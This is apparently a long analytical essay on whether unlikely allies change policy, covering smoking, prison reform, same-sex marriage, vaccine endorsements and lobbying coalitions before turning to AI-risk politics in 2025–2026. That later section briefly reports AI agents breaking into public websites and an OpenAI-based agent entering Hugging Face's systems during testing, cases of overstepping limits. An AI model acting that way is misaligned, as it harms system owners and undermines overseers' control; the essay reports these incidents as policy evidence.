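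Indoor smoking laws are harder to separate from Koop's influence. Minnesota had passed a broad one in 1975, so the movement didn't begin with him, but his 1986 report on second-hand smoke gave campaigners much of their evidence. If the later laws led people to quit, he deserves part of the credit. A statistical study that held indoor laws constant would exclude his influence through those laws, along with everyone else's. But the report came out only three years before he left office, so it probably did more to reduce smoking in the 1990s than in the years his admirers usually cite.

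### Prisons

The national incarceration rate, which covers local jails as well as prisons, fell 31% from 2010 to 2020, according to Just Security. It then rose 4.6% from 2021 to 2023, mostly in the first year. Just Security calls the earlier fall unprecedented, even after allowing for the pandemic.

The pandemic deserves more weight as a cause. About half of the ten-year fall came in 2020, according to Bureau of Justice Statistics figures. That year, courts suspended trials, jails released people early and many prisons stopped accepting new prisoners. None of these measures depended on conservatives endorsing them. Some of the increase in 2021 was probably due to courts and prisons returning to normal, so it is only weak evidence of a backlash.

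That leaves a decline of about 16% between 2010 and 2019. Crime had been falling since the early 1990s, which reduces the number of prisoners, though slowly when many are serving long sentences. The recession that began in late 2007 left states short of money. In 2011 the Supreme Court upheld an order that California relieve its overcrowded prisons, and California accounted for most of that year's national fall in state prisoners. New York's prison population peaked in 1999, more than ten years before Right on Crime began, and conservative reformers had little to do with its decline.

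Public opinion had also changed. In *Incarceration Nation* (2016), the political scientist Peter Enns combined decades of survey questions into a single measure of how harshly Americans wanted to treat criminals. Punitiveness rose until the mid-1990s and then declined, and it tended to change before imprisonment did. If Enns is right, the public had been becoming less punitive for about fifteen years when Right on Crime published its principles.

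Conservative reformers could still have mattered. Many Republican politicians had started their careers when voters punished leniency, and may not have noticed that voters had changed. Someone had to persuade them that attacks on leniency no longer worked, and they were more likely to believe Edwin Meese than a pollster for the ACLU. This would explain why legislators in Georgia and Mississippi acted when they did, but much less of the national decline, which also took place where Democrats governed.

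### Same-sex marriage

National support for same-sex marriage can rise because older people die while younger, more favourable ones reach adulthood, or because people who are already adults change their minds. An endorsement by a Republican senator can affect whether adults change their minds but has almost no influence on generational turnover.

In *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010*, Dawn Baunach (2012) separated the effect of people changing their minds from the effect of younger people replacing older ones. She used the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, to compare people born in the same years across surveys. If Americans born in the 1950s were more favourable in 2010 than in 1988, they must have changed their minds, because no younger people can have joined their group. Support for same-sex marriage rose from about 12% to 46% over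 the period, and most of the increase came from people changing their minds.

The best-known allies probably acted too late to have caused that change. Olson's lawsuit came only at the end of the period Baunach studied, and the New York senators, Obama and Portman all announced their support after it. They may have influenced what happened next, but by then nearly half the country already supported same-sex marriage.

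Personal contact is a more plausible cause, since gay people were coming out to their families throughout those years. But the link between knowing a gay person and supporting same-sex marriage exists partly because gay people are more likely to come out to those they expect to be kind about it.

Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck studied the courts' influence on public opinion in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017). In an experiment before the *Obergefell* ruling, participants who read that a favourable decision was likely became more supportive of same-sex marriage, and also thought other Americans were more supportive. Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 people five times, before and after the ruling. Afterwards people believed that more of their fellow citizens accepted same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes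 had not changed.

This matters for judging identity vouching, which also works by changing what people think others in their group will accept. A legislator who has long favoured a reform may vote for it once she learns that respected colleagues favour it too. The vouching would have decided her vote, but an opinion poll would show no change in her views or her voters'. National trends can therefore understate the influence of unlikely allies inside institutions while overstating their influence on the public.

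### Experiments on the messenger

Experiments remove the problem of timing, because the researchers decide who hears from an unexpected speaker. Brian Harrison and Melissa Michelson ran a series of them for *Listen, We Need to Talk* (2017), attributing support for gay rights to people who shared the audience's religion, race, party or favourite sport. These endorsements often raised support, especially when the audience hadn't expected them, though some experiments found no clear difference. Harrison and Michelson argue that a fan who hears a star from his team endorse gay marriage has to reconcile two things he thought did not go together, and may do so by reconsidering his view of marriage.

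An experiment on climate change tested more closely whether surprise itself matters. In *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (2018), Benegal and Scruggs asked whether a Republican could correct false claims more effectively than a scientist or a Democrat. They recruited 970 people online for a pilot and 1,338 for the main study (*Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?*, The Monkey Cage, 2018). Everyone read an article in which a Republican politician cast doubt on climate science. Some read only that, while the rest also read a correction stating the scientific consensus, attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

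Republicans and independents were most likely to accept the science when the correction came from a Republican. The difference was largest on whether climate change is a serious problem, where a Republican's correction did up to 15% better than a scientist's. A correction from a Democrat did only slightly better than no correction.

Democrats also responded more to a Republican than to a Democrat, which party loyalty cannot explain. The result fits the idea that an endorsement carries more weight when it comes from someone who seemed unlikely to give it. Republican participants had two reasons to listen, the shared party and the unexpected endorsement, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

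As in the experiments on conversion messages, participants answered soon after reading, and they heard nobody dispute the Republican's correction. Conditions outside the experiment were less favourable. In March 2018 Gallup found that 35% of Republicans thought human activity was causing global warming, down from 40% a year earlier. Senator Lindsey Graham and a few other Republicans were defending the science at the time, but the head of the Environmental Protection Agency was attacking it. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who had called for action on climate change, had lost his primary in 2010. His defeat would make a later Republican's statement more credible, because listeners could see that he might lose his own primary for making it, but it also gave other Republicans a reason not to speak.

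### Republicans and the Covid-19 vaccine

In 2021 Republicans were much less willing than Democrats to be vaccinated against Covid-19. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Sophia Pink and colleagues, 2021), a survey experiment with 1,480 participants, tested whether endorsements by Republican leaders could help. Among unvaccinated Republicans, those who saw leading Republicans endorse the vaccine reported intentions to get it that were 7.0% higher than those who saw Democrats endorse it, and 5.7% higher than a neutral group. The Democratic endorsement seems to have done some harm, since those who saw it were less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated.

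*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) compared a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine with one of an expert giving facts about it. Trump voters who watched the Trump video were 85% more likely than a control group to say yes rather than no to vaccination. Only 387 people took part, all unvaccinated Trump voters, so the true effect could be far smaller.

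*Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, a trial run in April 2021, found only mixed evidence that Trump was an especially effective recommender for conservatives. The researchers suggested that timing explained the difference from some earlier studies, which had asked about a hypothetical vaccine in the summer of 2020. By April 2021 half of American adults had received a dose, and those who had not were harder to persuade.

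The largest set of experiments, reported in *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), gives the most reason for caution. The ten experiments had a total of 85,191 respondents between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, the researchers asked nearly 15,000 people whether they would take a safe and effective vaccine, and told some of them who had endorsed it. Trump's endorsement made strong Republicans more willing and Democrats less willing, and reduced willingness across the whole sample by about nine points. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease expert, raised willingness by about five and a half points, with no clear difference between the parties. When both men endorsed the vaccine, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

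Trump was not much of an unlikely ally that month, because he was president, an election was weeks away, and he wanted credit for a quick vaccine. People who distrusted him could suppose he would endorse it whether or not it was safe, so his support did not reassure them.

By April 2021, endorsements from less partisan figures had also stopped helping. Baxter-King and colleagues asked 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated about eight endorsements, from Trump to the basketball player LeBron James. On average, each endorsement either had no detectable effect or made people less willing to get vaccinated. Biden's reduced willingness by about ten points and Obama's by about eleven, even though some of the respondents were Democrats. The researchers had not expected this, and they suggest that Democrats who were still unvaccinated may have had only weak ties to their party, or that any endorsement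 made people suspect something was wrong with the vaccine.

Facts and official guidance did better in the same project, though not in every test. In June 2021, telling people that the CDC recommended a mask policy increased support for it by six points. In October 2022, a message about the coming winter surge and the value of boosters increased people's intention to get a booster by more than eight points. The effects were similar for Republicans and Democrats. Campaigners who can't find a trusted Republican may therefore lose less than they fear if they instead publish plain information from an authority that isn't a politician.

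These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Pink and Robertson studied only people on Trump's side, and Baxter-King and colleagues also found that strong Republicans responded to him in 2020. The drop in the average came from everyone else who heard the message. A campaign that uses a divisive leader as its messenger needs a way to reach his followers without also reaching his opponents.

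### Trump's vaccine advertisement

In *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) counted vaccinations instead of asking people about their intentions. In October 2021 they spent nearly $100,000 on YouTube to show a 27-second advertisement made from Trump's pro-vaccine remarks on Fox News. They chose counties with low vaccination rates and randomly selected which would receive the advertisement. YouTube placed it on Fox's own channel more often than on any other. It appeared 11.6 million times and reached about six million people in 1,014 counties.

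First doses rose by an estimated 103 in the average treated county, or about 104,000 in total. If that is right, each extra vaccination cost about a dollar, compared with about $24 in a Swedish trial of cash payments. The researchers also estimated that the campaign saved 839 lives, assuming that everyone who had a first dose because of it completed the course.

The estimate is very uncertain. The standard error is 79 vaccinations per county, so a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 52 to a gain of about 257. Larsen and colleagues reported a P value of 0.097 from a one-tailed test, which looks only for an increase, because they reasoned that a campaign for vaccination could only raise the numbers. But Baxter-King and colleagues had found that endorsements could put unvaccinated people off, and a two-tailed test, which also looks for a decrease, would give a P value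 of about 0.19. When Larsen and colleagues measured the share of residents vaccinated and gave larger counties more weight, the result was no longer significant even by their own standard.

The central estimate also looks high for a short advertisement. If it is right, one in every 58 people who saw any of the advertisement got vaccinated because of it, even though the viewers counted include people who had already had the vaccine and people who skipped the advertisement after five seconds. In the average county, only 12% of viewers watched to the end. The true effect, if there was one, was probably smaller, though at this price even a much smaller effect could have been worth the money.

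The advertisement seemed to have more effect in counties where Trump's support was below the median of 69.4% than where it was higher. This goes against the simplest explanation of why it might have worked, since his most committed supporters might have been expected to follow him most readily. Many of them may already have had firm views on the vaccine by late 2021. The trial also didn't test an advertisement with the same message from a doctor or an unknown actor, so it can show whether advertising Trump's endorsement worked better than doing nothing, but not whether Trump was the reason.

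### Do mixed coalitions win more often?

Conservative reformers influenced other politicians more directly than they influenced the public, so research on lobbying may be a better guide to what they achieved. According to *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019), when different kinds of groups lobby together, they have trouble organising and risk their reputations, but they can show policymakers that groups whose interests usually conflict agree on something.

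LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* describes Geoff Lorenz's study of more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to take up a bill when its supporters came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things being equal, and campaign donations made almost no difference. Lorenz argues that committee chairs have time for only a few bills and want those that can survive later votes. A varied group of supporters suggests that a bill will appeal to legislators from many kinds of district. Variety seemed to matter more when different parties controlled parts of the government and a bill needed wider support to pass.

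His results do not prove that diversity gets a bill through. A moderate, well-drafted bill may attract varied supporters and also appeal to a committee chair, with neither causing the other. He also measured the variety of interests in a coalition, not its mix of left and right. A coalition of unions, farmers and hospitals could be very diverse without including any conservatives.

Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, treated the two separately. She examined nearly 350 rules that federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies must invite public comments on a draft rule before they finish it, and they often copy suggested wording into the final version. Dwidar measured a coalition's influence by how much of its language reappeared there, adjusting for other differences. Coalitions that combined different types of organisation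 had more influence. Her example, in the Niskanen Center podcast *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), was a company such as Sony working with the ACLU. Coalitions that combined Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups, such as the ACLU and the National Rifle Association, did not have more influence.

This null result is the most direct evidence against the idea that an alliance of left and right has special power. But agency officials don't face primaries, so they have little use for the political protection that Right on Crime offered state legislators. They want to know whether a proposal will work and survive in court. Mixed coalitions may matter more in a legislature, where members have to explain their votes.

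Jesse Crosson told Grossmann (2025), in *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, that coalitions of unlikely allies in Congress are as effective as ever when they form, and perhaps more so. His evidence comes from a book still in progress. Since the 1990s, interest groups have shown loyalty to one party by taking its side on issues outside their own field. This makes partners on the other side harder to find, so a coalition that forms anyway sends a stronger signal. Crosson said he had heard that groups often have to hide work across party lines from their own members, as a gun-rights organisation might when working with an environmental group on land conservation. The prison coalition that never gave itself a name took a similar precaution.

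If these coalitions are so hard to build, the ones that exist probably formed around unusually promising causes. They would then succeed often even if the alliance added nothing. Left and right came together on prison reform after crime had fallen, so that reform might also have succeeded without the alliance.

How much an unlikely alliance helps may also depend on public attention. *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) covers 50 issues in five European countries. According to the University of Copenhagen's summary, diverse coalitions were more likely to succeed than coalitions of similar groups on prominent issues, but less likely on issues that got little public attention. A minister who must defend a decision in public may value being able to say that business and its critics both wanted it. For a technical change that few people will notice, recruiting an unlikely partner may not be worth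 the effort.

MSUToday's *Special interest groups bipartisan in Congress, MSU scholar finds* describes a study of more than 17,000 bills over four years, in which Matt Grossmann and Kurt Pyle found that interest-group coalitions had little influence on whether legislation advanced, whichever side they took. Grossmann had expected them to help. Lorenz studied the variety of a bill's supporters and looked at one early stage, so both studies could be right, but together they make a large effect unlikely.

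In *Strange Bedfellows*, Phinney (2017) studied a single law, the federal welfare reform of 1996, and how advocates for the poor, who had little money or electoral power, worked with unlikely partners before it passed. Coalitions let them pool resources and show legislators that their concerns were widely shared, and they chose different partners for different issues. For instance, some opponents of abortion also opposed a "family cap", which would have denied extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare, because they feared it would lead to more abortions. The Senate removed the cap from its bill in September 1995, but Congress still passed a law the next year that most advocates for the poor hated. A case study like this can show how an alliance worked on a clause, but it has no comparison to show what would have happened without the alliance.

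### Comparing the cases

Votes come closest to providing such a comparison, because the count shows what would have happened if some members had voted the other way. New York's marriage bill passed the state Senate with one vote to spare, so the four Republicans who voted for it were decisive together but not individually. They gave couples there at most four more years of same-sex marriage, because *Obergefell* would have brought it to New York anyway.

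Olson's lawsuit similarly restored same-sex marriage in California two years before *Obergefell*. But he told critics that somebody else would have sued if he had not, which reduces the credit he can claim. California's voters might also have repealed Proposition 8 in the meantime, as the established gay-rights groups had hoped.

It is much harder to credit anyone with persuading the public. Even when researchers know exactly what was sent and when, as with the 1988 AIDS mailing, they may have no group who missed it to compare with those who received it.

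In the table below, "strong" means the result would very probably have been different without the allies. "Moderate" means documents or participants link the allies to the result, but it might well have happened anyway. "Weak" means the evidence is mainly timing or publicity.

| Case | Route | Result in question | Evidence that the allies caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koop on smoking | Public office | Fewer smokers by 1989 | Weak: most of the fall continued an earlier trend |
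| Koop's AIDS report | Public office | Frank official advice on condoms and sex education | Strong: White House staff later tried to remove the passage on condoms |
| Tobacco heirs and models | Persuading the public | Advertising limits and higher taxes | Weak: much coverage, but no law known to depend on them |
| Wigand and Williams | Supplying evidence | Settlements with cigarette makers | Moderate: their evidence hurt the defence, but states were already suing |
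| Colson and Nolan | Vouching | Conservative leaders and donors took up prison reform | Moderate: Gingrich and two donors credit them |
| Right on Crime | Vouching | Reforms in Republican states | Moderate for political cover, weak for the number of prisoners |
| Olson | Professional standing | Same-sex marriage restored in California in 2013 | Moderate: his suit achieved it, but others might have done so |
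| Four New York Republicans | Votes | Marriage law of 2011 | Strong: the bill would have failed without two of them |
| Twelve Republican senators | Votes | Respect for Marriage Act of 2022 | Strong: the bill needed at least ten |
| Converts in marriage advertisements | Persuading the public | Four ballot victories in 2012 | Weak: national opinion was rising at least as fast |

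## Unexpected voices on AI risk since 2025

When a Reynolds heir attacked cigarettes or a Republican senator backed same-sex marriage, everyone could see which side he came from. It is harder to identify who opposes action against AI catastrophe. The opponents could include AI companies, officials who favour light regulation and the Republican Party.

### Who belongs to the opposing camp?

AI companies have the most to lose from regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that election-spending groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump call AI safety campaigners "doomers". But some company leaders are among the loudest of these campaigners. In September 2026, CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* described AI chief executives calling for a slowdown while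 Trump wanted to speed up.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drafted a federal safety bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to test their models, admit outside evaluators and report major incidents. To block a model, the government would have to show a federal judge a foreseeable risk that the model would soon kill or badly injure over 50 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. The bill would also override some state laws. A company can therefore ask for regulation and still try to limit it, so a warning from an AI executive surprises people less than the same warning from a cigarette executive would have.

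*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by an advocacy group, found that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. It also found that 86% of all respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) describes four factions on the right. "Accelerationists" want AI companies left alone, while populists worry about jobs, social conservatives about families, and national security hawks about China. Tim Estes, who founded a company that makes the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that the last three make up more than 80% of Trump's base, though he gave no source for the figure.

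The accelerationist officials around Trump and the investors who support them are the closest thing to an opposing camp. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has dismissed the existential risk of AI, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Trump wrote in September 2026 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". Conservatives who warn of AI catastrophe are therefore unlikely allies mainly because they contradict the president.

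Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, is an unexpected voice on AI risk, but he has his own quarrel with the industry. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), he said the fundamental question about AI was "Who controls the country?", technology billionaires or the American people. He would have a reason to attack AI companies even if their products posed no risk of catastrophe, so his warning is weak evidence that they do. But his history with Trump lets him show the president's supporters that they can disagree with the White House about AI and still be loyal.

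### Speeches, statements and letters

Most of the unexpected voices have tried to persuade the public or to make concern about AI respectable among conservatives:

| Date | Initiative | Unexpected voices | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Speech to the National Conservatism Conference | Geoffrey Miller | Respectability among conservatives |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck | Public persuasion |
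| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Bannon, Beck, a conservative think tank | Respectability on both left and right |
| May 2026 | Letter to Trump | More than 60 of his allies | Respectability among Trump's supporters |
| July 2026 | Open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees of AI companies | Public persuasion by insiders |
| September 2026 | Request for a vote on an AI bill | Senator Josh Hawley | Votes |

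Miller is a psychology professor who calls himself a conservative and has followed AI for 35 years. He thought AI safety campaigners, most of whom lean left, were neglecting the people in power. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) describes his speech in Washington, at a conference with about 1,200 registered attendees, including many of the administration's staff. He had noticed that people seemed oddly unconcerned about extinction, so he covered it briefly and spent most of the speech on what superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would do to people who survived it.

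His whole argument was moral reframing. He said superintelligent systems would be like immigrants who took every job and never assimilated. He warned that husbands would no longer be breadwinners, young people would prefer artificial partners to marriage, and the industry would have built a false god. He called for a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development and urged conservatives to treat the developers as "traitors to our nation".

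Miller judged the talk "pretty successful" because it brought good questions and interest from conservative media, including an interview with Bannon's *War Room*. But the audience was probably receptive already, since other speakers attacked AI over unemployment, censorship and transhumanism. One commenter, Kaj Sotala, objected that Miller had listed rationalists, the online community that did much of the early work on AI risk, among the enemies of religion. Conservatives who believed Miller might ignore the people who had studied the danger longest. Miller replied that technical safety work often just makes companies look responsible, and that moral stigma was the main weapon campaigners had.

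A month later Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a one-sentence statement alongside Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the statement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* discloses that the institute gives money to Transformer's publisher. A poll released with the statement found that 30% of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would wait for confirmation that it was safe and controllable. The poll shows that much of the public already agreed with the statement,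 but it can't show that the signatories persuaded anyone.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 was broader, with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". Labour unions signed it. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Beck, Bernie Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were "fighting for the same thing". This is a transpartisan coalition, though the newspaper adds that the new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. A union, for example, can support human control of AI because it wants to protect jobs.

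Axios' *Scoop: 60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* reports that Humans First, a conservative group, organised the May 2026 letter to Trump. The signatories included Bannon, Humans First chairwoman Amy Kremer, and Brendan Steinhauser, who had helped build the Tea Party movement and run John Cornyn's Senate campaign. They wanted mandatory testing and government approval before companies deployed potentially dangerous systems, and compared AI with nuclear power and aviation. They praised Trump's "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" and directed their criticism at "unelected elites", so a Trump supporter could agree with them without criticising him.

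Other conservatives took the opposite view. Robert Maginnis, a senior fellow at the Family Research Council, shared the signatories' distrust of Silicon Valley but rejected their remedy. In The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026), he recalled that the federal tax agency had singled out 292 conservative groups for scrutiny, and he warned that a power to approve AI systems would outlast any one president. The council had helped make prison reform respectable when its president, Tony Perkins, signed Right on Crime's principles, and it now employed a critic of AI licensing.

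Even Sanders and Bannon, the coalition's best-known pair, disagree about who should act. Both spoke at a conference in Washington on 15 September 2026. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law, while Bannon expected legislation to be "enormously complicated" and preferred that Trump use his executive powers. Bannon's plan would be quicker, but it depends on Trump, who had called the danger a hoax the day before the conference.

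### Hawley and the search for Republican votes

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, can also vote on AI legislation. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have a bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. In September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November elections. Hawley's vote would count even though his support for the bill was hardly a surprise, since he had already criticised Trump's attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

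Other Republicans have written bills with Democrats. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Moran also became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members from both parties.

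The November 2026 elections changed how many Republican allies a campaign needs. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a united Democratic Party would still need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Republican Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had tried to block the 2016 federal sentencing bill, told WFTV (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*) that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

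A large majority may also make Democrats less willing to compromise. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI systems. After the election Trahan began to revise it, and Lau and colleagues note a report that she might go ahead without Obernolte. The House could pass her version with only Democratic votes, but she would lose a co-author who could help her win Republican votes in the Senate.

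The election result does not show that voters fear AI catastrophe either. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills.

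### Employees and inside evidence

The employees who published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 had knowledge that Bannon and Hawley lack. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke publicly about the existential risks of their companies' products. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop: Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* that one of them, Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, would join Sanders and Bannon at the Washington conference.

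Solender credits the September warnings with reviving existing bipartisan bills. But in their own letter, Hawley and Blumenthal cited recent incidents in which groups of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into public websites. In the best-known case, an agent built on OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, during an internal test. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed this. As with the tobacco insiders, legislators had more to work with when they had a fact that other people could investigate than when they had only an insider's alarm.

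The details also exposed a weakness in the bill. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, but the Hugging Face breach began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released. Campaigners need employees who can explain such details to the people drafting laws. Those employees may do more good that way than by signing another letter.

Warnings from senior executives have become common. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* includes reactions from politicians such as Sanders and the Arizona Democrat Yassamin Ansari, who wanted to ban superintelligence. They could now quote Wang, but there is no sign that he changed the mind of anyone who had opposed regulation.

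### What the White House did

In June 2026, a month after the Humans First letter, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. This was part of what the signatories had asked for, but other events probably influenced the order more than their letter did. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) attributes the order to worries about cybersecurity, and Axios had reported that the White House was already considering stronger rules when the letter arrived.

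On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls to watch for dangerous capabilities and stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team to verify that those controls work and fix any problems.
3. Outside auditors to assess the controls independently.
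4. An independent committee of the company's board to review the audits and enforce repairs.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It therefore lacks the two things Bannon had called essential, mandatory testing and government approval. A draft bill under negotiation in the Senate that month came closer to his position. It would have let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

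The administration's position shifted a little further in October, when Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. Clayton said the force was considering mandatory incident reporting and that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited a recent case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Trump's allies may have made it easier for Clayton to say this, but incidents like this gave him a more immediate reason.

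### Does it matter who gives the warning?

No known published experiment has randomly varied who delivers a warning of AI catastrophe, so the evidence consists of polls and focus groups. Researchers could run such an experiment cheaply by randomly attributing the same warning to Bannon, a university scientist or no one.

The most relevant study is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial to register their reactions as they listen. In the first round, in summer 2026, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face breach, which most participants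 had never heard of. Many were horrified, and future risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

The comparison is loose because the researchers did not assign people to the two scripts at random. They also made other changes, such as admitting in the second script that the danger sounded like science fiction. Still, the result suggests that an example of what AI has already done may persuade conservatives who discount the executives' warnings. Participants in the first round also supported all six regulations that Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

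Listeners may think an executive gains from warning that his own product could kill everyone, even though the warning seems to go against his interest and so ought to be persuasive. According to the Blaze Media article, when Amodei predicts mass unemployment, he is also telling investors how large his market could be. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety fears to get rules that keep out competitors. Listeners who think executives would issue such warnings even if the warnings were false have little reason to believe them.

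Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) quoted Musk calling AI a greater danger than nuclear warheads. The warning made an impression on many respondents, but most did not trust him to manage the risk, and several pointed out that he was building the technology himself. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, one in five said nobody. Trusted sources included university researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists. These answers are an imperfect guide to persuasion, since people may be persuaded by a speaker they would not name in a survey.

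*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that there is little strong evidence that prominent warnings from authority figures have increased public interest in regulating AI. The warnings may have failed because people respond badly to talk of extinction, whoever is speaking. If so, recruiting more surprising speakers would not help much.

### What happens when a campaign approaches fifty opponents

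Campaigns also choose which speakers the public hears from. In the earlier example, an opponent endorses a claim with probability 0.20 if it is true and 0.02 if it is false, so her endorsement raises a listener's belief from 30% to about 81%. This assumes the listener would have heard about this opponent whether or not she endorsed the claim. But a campaign is more likely to approach many opponents and publicise the ones who agree.

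Suppose the campaign approaches 50 people, who decide independently, and shows the public one who says yes. If the claim is true, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.80⁵⁰, or nearly 100%. If the claim is false, it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Because the campaign would probably have found someone either way, a listener who knows how it found its speaker should raise his belief from 30% to only 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.64), or about 40%.

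The listener could learn more if the campaign published the refusals it received. The campaign should expect ten acceptances if the claim is true and one if it is false. If the listener learned that exactly five opponents had accepted, his belief would rise to about 82%, almost the same as in the original example. Four acceptances would leave his belief at 27%, slightly lower than where it started, and with one he should conclude that the claim was almost certainly false. These figures assume that the opponents decide independently. If some of the May letter's signatories joined because Bannon had, the signatures add less evidence than 60 separate decisions would.

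The same problem can arise without a recruiter. America has thousands of conservative politicians and commentators, so almost any claim will have a few supporters among them. Reporters look for those supporters because an unexpected alliance makes a good story.

Votes do not lose value in this way. Andrew Cuomo needed three Republican senators to pass New York's marriage bill, and each vote in favour counted the same however many others had refused. If Democrats need four Republican senators for an AI bill, they can ask every Republican in the chamber without making the four who agree any less useful.

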